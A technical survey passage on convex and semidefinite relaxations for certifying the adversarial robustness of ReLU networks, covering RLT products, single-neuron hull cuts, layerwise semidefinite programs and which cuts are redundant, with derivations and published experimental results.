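The pre-activation z is a weighted sum of several inputs, but the triangle bounds the output using only z, not the individual inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show how loose this bound can be in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. They add up an even number n of inputs, each between −γ and γ, and set them alternately to γ and −γ, so the sum is 0. This point is a corner of the input box and not an average of other points in it, so the tightest convex relaxation allows only the correct output,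 0. The big-M relaxation allows outputs up to γn/2, which is 50 for 100 inputs between −1 and 1.

### Multiplying by d and 1 − d

Level 1 of the Sherali-Adams hierarchy multiplies every constraint by d and by 1 − d. Suppose that z = w·x + b and that each input satisfies lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and let pᵢ be the lifted variable for xᵢd. The useful products are these (own derivation):

1. Multiplying y ≤ U·d by 1 − d gives y − yd ≤ 0, because d(1 − d) = 0. Multiplying y ≥ 0 by 1 − d gives y − yd ≥ 0. The lifted variable for yd therefore equals y.
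2. Multiplying y ≥ z and y ≤ z − L(1 − d) by d gives yd ≥ zd and yd ≤ zd. Together with the first step, this yields y = zd, or y = w·p + b·d.
3. Multiplying y ≥ z by 1 − d gives w·(x − p) + b(1 − d) ≤ 0.
4. Multiplying the input bounds gives lᵢd ≤ pᵢ ≤ uᵢd and lᵢ(1 − d) ≤ xᵢ − pᵢ ≤ uᵢ(1 − d), which are the McCormick inequalities for xᵢ and d.

These constraints, with y ≥ 0, describe the convex hull of the ReLU over its whole input box. For any solution with d strictly between 0 and 1, the input vectors p/d and (x − p)/(1 − d) both lie in the box by step 4. At p/d the pre-activation is y/d ≥ 0, so the neuron outputs y/d. At (x − p)/(1 − d) the pre-activation is at most 0 by step 3, so the neuron outputs 0. Averaging these two points of the graph with weights d and 1 − d gives x and y. If d is 0 or 1, step 4 forces p to be 0 or x respectively, and the point lies on the graph itself. The same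 argument shows that the last level is exact in general, and with a single 0-1 variable, level 1 is the last level.

Anderson and colleagues state the same system without mentioning RLT. They derive it from older work on unions of polyhedra. In their derivation, the vectors p and x − p are two copies of the input, one for each state of the neuron.

For y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the weights are 1 and the constant is 0, so step 2 gives y = p₁ + p₂. Step 4 includes p₁ ≤ d and p₂ ≤ x₂ + 1 − d. Adding these two limits cancels d and leaves

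y ≤ x₂ + 1.

At the point (1, −1), the triangle allows y to reach 1, but this cut limits it to 0, the true value. Swapping the inputs gives y ≤ x₁ + 1, which also limits y to its true value at (−1, 1). The triangle's upper edge, y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, is the average of the two cuts, so it becomes redundant.

The cuts also certify the example with two neurons, y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the margin 5/2 − y₁ − y₂, where the triangles failed with a minimum margin of −½. The cuts give y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least ½, and this bound is exact (own calculation). Each cut concerns only one neuron, but the two work together because both involve x₂ separately from x₁, unlike the triangles.

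### The same hull without lifted variables

The lifted variables make the linear program much larger because every neuron needs its own copy of all its inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Anderson and colleagues gives 89,384 continuous variables, compared with 984 for the big-M model (own calculation). They add that formulations of this type often perform worse than expected in branch-and-bound solvers.

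*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) addresses this growth by lifting sums of inputs. Its simplest form splits the whole weighted sum w·x into an on part and an off part, which takes only one additional variable per neuron. The products then contain no information about individual inputs, so the result is the triangle again. Lifting the partial sums of a few groups of inputs gives a relaxation between the triangle and the full hull (own calculation).

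One can also eliminate the lifted variables. Assume that all weights are positive, since a negative weight only swaps the roles of lᵢ and uᵢ. Each pᵢ in the equation y = w·p + b·d has two upper limits, uᵢd and xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − d). Choosing one for each input gives a valid upper limit on y, and n inputs allow 2ⁿ choices. In the example, choosing p₁ ≤ d and p₂ ≤ x₂ + 1 − d gave y ≤ x₂ + 1. If L and U come from interval arithmetic, choosing the first limit for every input gives y ≤ U·d, and choosing the second for every input gives y ≤ z − L(1 − d). The big-M model thus contains two of the 2ⁿ inequalities (own calculation).

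Anderson and colleagues' shorter conference paper, also titled *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), proves that this family, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the input bounds, describes the hull exactly, and that every inequality in the family is necessary. A neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ of these inequalities, too many to list, but a solver can find the most violated one without listing them. At a given point, it computes both limits for each input, keeps the smaller one and adds up the results. If y is larger than this total, the solver adds the inequality formed by the limits it kept. This takes time linear in the number of inputs.

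Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, remove d as well, so that only the inputs and the output remain. For fixed inputs, the total of the smaller limits depends on d alone. Its slope is U when d is small and L when d is close to 1. In between, the slope drops by wᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ) each time d passes the relative position of an input in its interval,

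tᵢ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The largest output that the hull allows is the maximum of this total, which lies where the slope turns negative. Finding it takes three steps:

1. Sort the inputs by tᵢ and start with the slope U.
2. Subtract wᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ) for one input after another, and stop at the first input h that would make the slope negative.
3. With I as the set of inputs before h, and s as the slope just before h, add the inequality y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) + s·tₕ, where the sum runs over I.

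Anderson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3/2), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Take the point (1, 0). The largest pre-activation is ½, so the slope starts at ½. x₂ comes first because t₂ = 0, and subtracting its weight of 1 would make the slope −½. So h = 2, the set I is empty, and the inequality is y ≤ ½x₂. At (1, 0) this allows only y = 0, while the triangle allows values up to ¼.

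Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' formula gives up to 1,260 inequalities of this kind for 10 inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for 100. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, but they show how to find the right inequality in linear time without it. The relaxation that uses the full hull of every neuron can therefore be solved in polynomial time, at least in theory.

### What the hull gained on trained networks

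Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of these cuts made exact verification on MNIST with Gurobi, a commercial solver, orders of magnitude faster. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the cuts in an incomplete verifier. For every bound, they solved the linear program with the triangles, added the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and did this three times. They used the first 1,000 images of each dataset, except those the network misclassified.

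The table shows how many images each method certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. kPoly is a verifier by Singh and colleagues that relaxes several neurons of a layer jointly, and its results come from their earlier experiments. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no adversarial example, so it is an upper limit on the number any verifier could certify.

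| Network | ε | Triangle relaxation | Triangle plus hull cuts | kPoly | No successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 201 (51) | 429 (137) | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 223 (386) | 384 (759) | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 344 (218) | 601 (403) | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 307 (2,825) | 528 (3,451) | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 242 (23) | 436 (55) | 347 | 746 |
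| MNIST, large convolutional, trained for certification | 0.3 | 743 (25) | 771 (102) | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 2/255 | 373 (38) | 398 (105) | 399 | 482 |

On the five networks with ordinary training, the cuts raised the number of certified images by 72% to 113%, and computation took 1.2 to 2.7 times as long (own calculation). The gains on the other two networks were small. A faster variant, which uses the same inequalities inside bound propagation, certified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks.

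A large gap remains for the networks with ordinary training. On the first, 413 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Weak attacks may explain part of the gap, but the relaxation also has a known source of error. It is exact for one neuron whose inputs vary freely within a box, but in deeper layers the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons and depend on each other. Anderson and colleagues point out that exact descriptions of single neurons need not combine into an exact description of the network.

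### Products across several neurons

Even in the first layer, combining the exact hulls of individual neurons can give a loose relaxation. Let a single input x range from −1 to 1, with y₁ = max(0, x), y₂ = max(0, x − ½) and the margin 5/8 − y₁ + 2y₂. The true minimum is ⅛, at x = ½. With only one input, each neuron's hull over the input box is the same as its triangle, so the cuts from the previous section do not tighten the relaxation. At x = ½, the point y₁ = ¾, y₂ = 0 is feasible in the relaxation and gives a margin of −⅛ (own calculation).

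A product that involves both neurons closes this gap. Let d₁ be the on/off variable of the first neuron, so that y₁ equals the lifted variable for xd₁. Multiplying y₂ ≥ x − ½ by d₁ gives y₂d₁ ≥ y₁ − ½d₁. Multiplying y₂ ≥ 0 by 1 − d₁ gives y₂d₁ ≤ y₂. Combining the two yields y₁ ≤ y₂ + ½d₁, and therefore

y₁ − y₂ ≤ ½.

The margin is then at least ⅛ + y₂, so its minimum is ⅛, as it should be.

Level 1 suffices here because only the first neuron needs an on/off variable. The margin contains y₂ with a positive coefficient, so minimising the margin pushes y₂ down to the larger of 0 and x − ½. Xu and colleagues use this property and rewrite each ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 to show that about half of the on/off variables in the last hidden layer are unnecessary. They also show that the intermediate layers allow no such reduction unless P = NP. Their verifier therefore treats each intermediate layer as the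 last one while computing that layer's bounds. They report up to 40% fewer timeouts than β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier.

In general, a group of k neurons with k on/off variables needs level k, where the lifted variables contain a weight and a copy of the inputs for every on/off pattern of the group. The averaging argument for one neuron also applies to the group, so the products describe the group's joint hull. If the group contains every unstable neuron in the network, the relaxation gives the exact minimum margin.

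The number of weights and copied inputs doubles with each neuron. For 100 inputs, the joint hull needs 808 of them for 3 neurons and 103,424 for 10. Some patterns may be impossible, as in the example above, where the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off, but checking this also takes computation. On a whole network with 784 inputs and 200 unstable neurons, multiplying the input bounds and each neuron's four constraints by every d and 1 − d produces 947,200 cuts at level 1, and level 2 produces about 188 million (own calculation).

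Relaxing small groups of neurons jointly takes less computation if one leaves out the inputs. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes the k-ReLU framework of Singh and colleagues, on which kPoly is based. The framework first computes bounds that relate the pre-activations of several neurons, then turns them into joint bounds on the outputs. In the example with two neurons and two inputs, the pre-activations add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If both neurons are on, the outputs equal the pre-activations, so their sum is also at most 2. If at most one is on, the sum is at most either neuron's upper bound, which is 2. This gives the bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which does not contain x₁ or x₂ (own calculation).

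The hull cuts give the same result for that network one neuron at a time, but they fail in the example with a single input, where a joint bound succeeds. This may be why neither method is better throughout the table. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them, since kPoly already solves linear programs and could add the hull cuts to them.

High-degree products can also help certify robustness by bounding a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. LiPopt, introduced by Latorre and colleagues in 2020, computes such a bound using a linear hierarchy of these products. If K bounds this factor for the margin, with input changes measured by the largest change in any coordinate, then a margin above Kε at the original input proves robustness. The same bound can be used for many inputs, but it must hold where the network is steepest,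 so it can be much too loose for a particular image.

### RLT cuts in general solvers

A general solver can apply RLT to the mixed-integer model without using the fact that it describes a network. *Efficient Separation of RLT Cuts for Implicit and Explicit Bilinear Terms* adds this to SCIP, an academic solver, which searches for pairs of linear constraints that together encode a product with a 0-1 variable. The constraints y ≤ U·d and y ≤ z − L(1 − d) are such a pair, because together they are equivalent to y ≤ zd when d is 0 or 1. SCIP could then multiply z = w·x + b by d, replace zd using y ≤ zd, and replace each unknown product xᵢd by a McCormick bound. The resulting cut belongs to the exponential family of Anderson and colleagues (own derivation).

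This requires the model to keep z as a separate variable and the neuron to have few inputs. In the published experiments, SCIP skipped every product that contained more than 20 unknown terms, so a neuron with 100 varying inputs would not have produced a cut. The limit can be raised, but it exists because RLT cuts can take more time than they save. On mixed-integer linear problems from general benchmark libraries, the cuts increased the average solving time by 3%. On the hardest problems, which took at least 1,000 seconds with or without the cuts, they reduced the average solving time by 21% and the number of branching nodes by 28%.

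A single search of the preprint literature found no neural network verifier that applies RLT cuts, under that name, to the on/off variables. This is weak evidence that none exists, and the hull cuts are equivalent to the level-1 products for one neuron anyway. Papers that name RLT, such as *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), apply it to a semidefinite relaxation, in which the quadratic constraint y(y − z) = 0 replaces d.

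## The semidefinite relaxation to which the products are added

The semidefinite relaxation starts from the quadratic form of the certification problem, collects the lifted variables for all products in one matrix, and requires the whole matrix to be positive semidefinite.

### The lifted matrix

The vector v contains the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron outputs. The lifted matrix is P = vvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product vᵢvⱼ. For a single neuron y = max(0, x), v is (1, x, y), and the rows of P are (1, x, y), (x, x², xy) and (y, xy, y²). The first row contains the variables, and the other rows contain their products.

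Let P[xy] denote the entry in the place of xy. No constraint of the certification problem multiplies more than two variables, so every constraint is linear in the entries of P:

- y(y − w·x − b) = 0 becomes P[y²] − Σ wᵢP[xᵢy] − b·y = 0
- (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 becomes P[x²] ≤ (l + u)x − lu
- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b stay as they are.

The only remaining difficulty is the equation P = vvᵀ. A symmetric matrix P has this form, with 1 as the first entry of v, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, its rank is one (all rows are multiples of a single row) and it is positive semidefinite. Positive semidefinite means that aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. Only the rank condition is non-convex, so the relaxation drops it and keeps the other two, which leaves a semidefinite program.

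Semidefiniteness is related closely to RLT, since both linearise products that are known to be non-negative. RLT multiplies expressions whose signs are known, while semidefiniteness uses squares, which are non-negative whatever the sign of the expression. If P = vvᵀ, then aᵀPa = (a·v)², so requiring aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every a is the linearised form of requiring the square of every linear expression in the variables to be non-negative. For one variable, (x − t)² ≥ 0 gives P[x²] ≥ 2tx − t², the tangent to the parabola at t. The RLT cuts from the bounds include this tangent only for t = l and t = u. Semidefiniteness includes it for every t, and together the tangents give P[x²] ≥ x² (own derivation).

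The relaxation requires the matrix of products to be at least as large as the product of the variable vector with its transpose, whereas the true matrix equals that product. Lan and colleagues identify the missing opposite inequality as the source of the relaxation gap. For a single variable, that inequality is P[x²] ≤ x². No convex relaxation can impose it, because the points on or below a parabola, unlike those on or above it, do not form a convex set. The tightest convex substitute requires P[x²] to lie on or below the parabola's chord between the variable's bounds, l and u. Halfway between the bounds, this lets P[x²] exceed x² by up to (u − l)²/4 (own calculation).

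### Semidefiniteness and products together

Maximising x₁x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 shows how the two conditions complement each other. The true maximum is ¼, but the products alone gave ½ because they allowed the lifted squares X₁₁ and X₂₂ to be 0.

Semidefiniteness alone gives no finite bound on X₁₂, which can grow without limit if X₁₁ and X₂₂ grow with it. Both variables lie between 0 and 1, so one can add the chords X₁₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂₂ ≤ x₂. The linearised form of (x₁ − x₂)² ≥ 0 is 2X₁₂ ≤ X₁₁ + X₂₂, and with the chords this gives 2X₁₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The bound is again ½, and the relaxation reaches it when x₁, x₂ and all three lifted variables equal ½. This time X₁₁ and X₂₂ are too large, since the true squares are ¼. The matrix with these entries is still positive semidefinite because it is the average of the product matrices at (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though (1, 1) violates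 x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

Now combine the two. The cuts obtained by multiplying x₁ and x₂ by 1 − x₁ − x₂ add up to 2X₁₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − X₁₁ − X₂₂. Adding 2X₁₂ ≤ X₁₁ + X₂₂ cancels the squares and leaves

4X₁₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

The exact bound is ¼, and reaching it depends on multiplying the right constraints. The McCormick inequalities for x₁ and x₂ all hold at the false optimum of the semidefinite relaxation, so adding only those leaves the bound at ½ (own calculation).

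*Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Anstreicher, 2007) compares the two relaxations in general. For two variables between 0 and 1, the McCormick inequalities and their counterparts for the squares define a region in five dimensions, two for the variables and three for the lifted products. Adding the semidefinite constraint reduces the volume of this region by 75%, from 1/60 to 1/240. The share removed depends on the values of the two variables. It is eight ninths when both are ½ and approaches zero near some corners of the square. No convex relaxation can remove more, because the remaining region is the convex hull of the points with exact products. This holds for two variables in a box but fails once a further linear constraint cuts the box, as the example above shows.

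Anstreicher also tested 15 problems with 30 variables between 0 and 1, a quadratic objective and no other constraints. On average, the bound from RLT exceeded the true maximum by 76.94%, the bound from semidefiniteness with chords by 5.58%, and the combined bound by 0.41%. The combined gap was zero to two decimals in eight problems. Each separate bound took about one second to compute and each combined bound took more than 200, because semidefinite solvers are slow with large numbers of inequalities. However, when Anstreicher bounded how far apart n points in a unit square can be, adding the RLT cuts to the semidefinite relaxation did not change its value for any n up to 50.

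### The relaxation for ReLU networks

Raghunathan and colleagues built the semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth from the constraints listed above. It already contains one kind of RLT cut, the chord, which they impose on the inputs and on the outputs of every hidden layer that feeds another. When they left the chord out for the hidden layers, the relaxation failed on more than 90% of the test images.

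Because P is positive semidefinite, each row can be assigned a vector so that every entry of P is the dot product of the vectors for its row and column. The vector for the constant 1 has length one. A variable's value is the length of its vector's projection onto the constant's vector, and its lifted square is its vector's squared length. P has rank one exactly when all the vectors lie on one line, but the relaxation also allows vectors that do not.

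The ReLU constraint P[y²] = P[yz] makes the vector of y perpendicular to the vector of y − z. The vector of y therefore ends on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the end of the vector of z. The point of that sphere farthest along the constant's direction gives

y ≤ (z + √P[z²])/2.

The exact ReLU is (z + |z|)/2, so the relaxation in effect replaces |z| with √P[z²], which may be larger (own derivation). Constraints that keep the lifted squares small therefore tighten the relaxation, as Raghunathan and colleagues also conclude from the geometry.

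The formula also shows how the relaxation links neurons. In the example with y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and inputs between −1 and 1, the squares of the two pre-activations add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂². Their lifted versions therefore add up to at most 4, and the square roots of these lifted versions add up to at most 2√2. This gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the relaxation attains this value. The lower bound on the margin 5/2 − y₁ − y₂ is therefore about 0.09, which certifies the network, whereas the triangle relaxation could not (own calculation).

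The difference between the two relaxations grows with the number of neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues consider d inputs between −1 and 1 and m neurons whose weights are randomly 1 or −1, and maximise the sum of the outputs. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of at least md/2, while the semidefinite relaxation gives, with high probability, an upper bound of at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the triangle bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound like d^1.5.

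In a test on 1,000 random MNIST images with ε = 0.1, the semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image and the triangle relaxation took about five.

| Network | Wrong under attack | Not certified, semidefinite | Not certified, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 500, trained with a bound on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| One hidden layer of 500, trained against a linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% |
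| Hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50, trained on adversarial examples | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The semidefinite relaxation did well on all three networks, though none had been trained with it in mind. It slightly outperformed the linear relaxation even on the network trained against a linear relaxation.

### Looser than the triangle on one neuron

For a single neuron the order can be reversed. If z is itself an input with bounds l and u, the chord limits P[z²], and the upper limit on the output becomes

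y ≤ (z + √((l + u)z − lu))/2.

This curve meets the triangle's upper edge at z = l and z = u. If l = −u, the curve and the edge coincide. Otherwise, the curve lies above the edge between these two points (own derivation).

The relaxation is loose even for stable neurons, where the triangle relaxation is exact. If z lies between −4 and 0, the neuron is always off, but at z = −1 the formula allows y = ½ instead of 0. If z lies between 0 and 1, the neuron is always on, but at z = ¼ the formula allows y = ⅜ instead of ¼. For z between −4 and 1, the output can reach 25/24, more than the largest possible pre-activation (own calculation).

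Batten and colleagues fixed this weakness by adding the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program. The edge is linear in the first row of P, so it needs no new lifted variables. The new bound is at least as good as both the original semidefinite bound and the triangle bound. The original semidefinite relaxation was also weaker in practice on a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, where it verified fewer images than the triangle relaxation at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

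The edge also forces the output of a neuron that is always off to be 0, so one can make the program smaller by deleting that neuron's row and column from P, which doesn't change the bound.

### One matrix for each pair of layers

The size of P remains a problem. For a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 200 neurons, P has 1,985 rows. Batten and colleagues replaced it with one matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. For this network, that gives one matrix with 985 rows and five with 401 (own calculation). Each contains the constant 1, the outputs of one layer and the outputs of the next. Neighbouring matrices share a layer, and the program constrains their entries for that layer and its products to be equal.

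This layerwise relaxation has the same optimal value as the relaxation with a single large matrix P. Each neuron depends only on the layer before it, so no constraint uses a product of variables from layers further apart. The entries of P for those products can take any values that keep the matrix positive semidefinite, so the equivalence depends only on whether such values always exist.

Batten and colleagues use a theorem on chordal graphs, in which every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not adjacent in the cycle. If the known entries of a matrix form such a graph and every fully known block is positive semidefinite, one can fill in the remaining entries so that the whole matrix is positive semidefinite. The theorem applies to a chain of layers because its known entries form a chordal graph.

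The entries of each matrix are dot products of vectors. The first matrix has vectors for the constant, the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the second has vectors for the constant and the first and second hidden layers. Because the matrices agree on the entries for the constant and the first hidden layer, the vectors for these have the same lengths and angles in both sets, so the second set can be rotated until they coincide. The dot products between the inputs' vectors and the second layer's vectors then give the entries missing from both matrices. Repeating this adds one layer at a time (own derivation).

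The table shows the share of the first 100 MNIST test images that each method verified, with seconds per image in brackets. The first three networks are from Raghunathan and colleagues, whose published shares appear in the fourth column. Batten and colleagues measured the timings in that column, averaging over three images. A dash means there was no published share to quote.

| Network | No successful attack | Layerwise, with triangle edge | Original semidefinite | Triangle |
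|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 94% | 91% (160) | 82% (3,974) | 65% |
| Trained against a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% (12) | 80% (2,453) | 79% |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 84% (3,392) | 80% (17,726) | 35% |
| 6 × 100 | 91% | 75% (545) | – (2,456) | 21% |
| 9 × 100 | 86% | 35% (470) | – (2,386) | 18% |
| 6 × 200 | 96% | 92% (2,133) | – (16,030) | 30% |
| 9 × 200 | 91% | 42% (1,874) | – (19,698) | 27% |

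The new relaxation was between 4.5 and about 200 times as fast as the original (own calculation). The speed-up was largest for the network trained against a linear relaxation, probably because neurons that are always off were deleted. Far fewer of that network's neurons switch for a typical input than in the network trained with a gradient bound, where the speed-up was only about fivefold. The split cannot explain the largest speed-up, because a network with one hidden layer has only one pair of layers.

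The triangle relaxation does much better here than in the 2018 experiments, where it certified nothing on the adversarially trained network and 3% on the one trained with a gradient bound. Batten and colleagues used tighter pre-activation bounds, which may explain the improvement on the adversarially trained network but cannot explain it on the other, because that network has one hidden layer and interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for it. The advantage of the semidefinite relaxation is therefore still large, but probably smaller than it appears in the earlier table.

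On the two 6-layer networks, the layerwise relaxation verified far more images than kPoly and the hull cuts, whose published results lie between 43% and 60%. On the 9-layer networks it verified fewer, with 35% against 37% and 38% on the first and 42% against 51% and 53% on the second. With only 100 images, the difference on the first 9-layer network could easily be due to chance.

Batten and colleagues also tried a faster version in which neighbouring matrices agree only on the outputs of the shared layer, not on their products. It took 31 to 131 seconds on the four deep networks but verified only 18% to 33% of the images, at most three percentage points more than the triangle relaxation. Most of the gain on these networks therefore came from requiring neighbouring matrices to agree on the products as well.

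### When the relaxation is exact

If the optimal P has rank one, its first row contains a real input and the true outputs of the network, so the bound is exact. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies when this happens for a related problem. The task is to find the smallest change to an input a, in Euclidean distance, that brings the network's output within a radius ρ of a target t. Zhang calls the relaxation tight if its solution is unique and has rank one.

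For a single neuron with target t = 1, the relaxation is not tight exactly when a ≤ 0 and 1/(1 + |a|) ≤ ρ < 1. For a = −1 and ρ = 0.8, the output must reach 0.2, so the smallest change is 1.2, but the relaxation gives √1.08, or about 1.04. As ρ approaches 1, the true answer approaches 1, then drops to 0 at ρ = 1 because an output of 0 is then close enough. The relaxation's value instead declines continuously to 0 (own calculation).

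For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves tightness in the trivial case where the original output is already within ρ of the target, and also if

ρ < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wa − t‖∞ < t_min²/(2ρκ),

where t_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. The radius must be small, and the original pre-activations must not be too far from the target. The inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs.

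With several layers the relaxation is usually loose. Zhang illustrates this with max(0, max(0, x)), which equals max(0, x) but has a looser relaxation. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the first output between 0 and 1. At x = 0, the original relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues allows the first neuron to output ½ and the second to output about 0.60. Adding the triangle's edge prevents this increase from the first neuron to the second, because the second neuron is always on (own calculation).

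In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network, the solver found rank-one solutions 100% of the time for the first layer alone and 0% of the time for two or more layers. The solver is a local method that can miss such solutions, so the failures agree with the theory but do not prove that the relaxation was loose every time.

Zhang's result for one layer does not hold for the minimum margin over a box. The example with y₁ and y₂ has a single hidden layer, but its relaxation gap is about 0.41. Zhang also finds that the relaxation is generally loose for the ordinary problem of finding the nearest adversarial example, which the studied problem approaches as ρ grows.

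Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) come closer to the margin problem in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. They study DeepSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 to compute a region containing every output the network can produce for a given set of inputs. DeepSDP is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation with the same ReLU constraints. The relaxation can also include a constraint for each pair of neurons, though the exactness results do not need it. This constraint is the sum of two RLT cuts, each multiplying one neuron's output by the other's slack (own derivation).

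Azuma and colleagues give conditions under which the relaxation is exact in three cases: a single neuron, one layer with an ellipsoid of inputs, and one layer with a box of inputs. Even a single neuron needs a condition, because the relaxation overestimates its largest output whenever l < −3u (own calculation). For the box, which is the case that matters for pixel-wise changes, they reduce the problem to single neurons if the weight matrix is diagonal, so that each neuron depends on only one input. Trained networks do not normally have this structure.

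## Which products tighten the bound and which are redundant

Two papers seem to disagree on whether RLT cuts improve the semidefinite relaxation, but their cuts come from multiplying different constraints and keeping different parts of the products. In *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, Ma and Sojoudi proved that the relaxation already implies a certain RLT cut, and they concluded that adding such cuts only increases computation time. Two years later, Lan and colleagues added RLT cuts to the layerwise relaxation and obtained tighter bounds.

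### What the redundancy proof covers

Ma and Sojoudi started from the relaxation's two linear inequalities for each neuron, y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0, where s = y − z is the slack. For a single neuron these give three products, y², ys and s². The relaxation already contains ys = 0, and semidefiniteness makes the lifted square of y non-negative, so only s² is left to check.

For linear expressions f and g, let P[fg] be the combination of entries of P obtained by expanding their product. The cut is then P[s²] ≥ 0. Ma and Sojoudi derive it from a block decomposition of P, but a shorter argument is that the slack s is linear in the variables, so the semidefiniteness of P already makes P[s²] non-negative. Under the ReLU equation, P[s²] equals P[z²] − P[y²], so the cut only requires that the lifted square of the output, P[y²], not exceed that of the pre-activation, P[z²] (own derivation).

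A layer with many neurons also has products of two different slacks, s₁s₂, which are the off-diagonal entries of the matrix of slack products. Restricting these products can change the bound, because P has entries for them and semidefiniteness links those entries to the ones that the constraints use. Ma and Sojoudi dropped these products because they do not occur in the original quadratic problem, where no ReLU constraint multiplies two neurons of the same layer. They also left out the products of two different variables' bounds, because the relaxation contains each variable's bounds only as a quadratic constraint. The proposition is correct for the diagonal, but the conclusion about RLT in general does not follow from it.

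### Why squares are redundant and other products are not

Any positive semidefinite matrix P whose top-left entry is 1 is an average of product matrices vvᵀ, one for each of a set of points v (own derivation). The individual points need not satisfy the network's constraints, because the relaxation imposes them only on the average. The square of an expression is non-negative at every point, so its average is non-negative too. The product of two different expressions is negative wherever they have opposite signs, so its average can be negative.

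For example, let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, with y₁ = max(0, x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₂). Suppose we average the two cases (x₁, x₂) = (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4), setting both outputs to 0 in each. The average of each input is −0.1, the average of its square is 0.26, and the average of the product x₁x₂ is −0.24. These averages satisfy the relaxation because the outputs are at least as large as the average inputs, the ReLU equations hold when the outputs are 0, and the squares are below 1. But the slacks are −x₁ and −x₂, so P[s₁s₂] = −0.24, even though each slack is non-negative on average. The individual cases violate the ReLU constraints. In the first, neuron 1 has an input of 0.4 and should output 0.4 instead of 0.

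Lan and colleagues state that the slack-times-slack cut is weaker than semidefiniteness, without restricting the claim to the diagonal. The example disproves the claim for two different neurons. It also satisfies every cut that Lan and colleagues add (own calculation).

### How the 2022 cuts arise

Lan and colleagues add cuts that limit the entries of P. If all variables are non-negative, multiplying l ≤ x ≤ u by another variable x′ gives

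l·x′ ≤ P[xx′] ≤ u·x′.

Imposing this directly for all pairs in two consecutive layers with n and m neurons takes 2(n + m)² inequalities. Lan and colleagues instead multiply the bounds together, which implies the same limits with fewer inequalities. For two layers of 200 neurons, their full set has 199,600 inequalities rather than 320,000 (own calculation).

Between layers, let x be a variable that feeds a neuron, with bounds l and u, and let the neuron's output y lie between 0 and U. The cuts are

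- from y(x − l) ≥ 0: P[xy] ≥ l·y
- from y(u − x) ≥ 0: P[xy] ≤ u·y
- from (U − y)(x − l) ≥ 0: P[xy] ≤ U·x + l·y − lU

These are three of the four McCormick inequalities. Lan and colleagues omit the fourth, which comes from (U − y)(u − x) ≥ 0, and their relaxation does not imply it. A counterexample is y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The cases (x₁, x₂, y) = (1.1, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 1.1, 0.9) average to a point that satisfies the relaxation and all the added cuts, but the average of (1 − y)(1 − x₁) over the two cases is −0.005, which violates the fourth inequality (own calculation).

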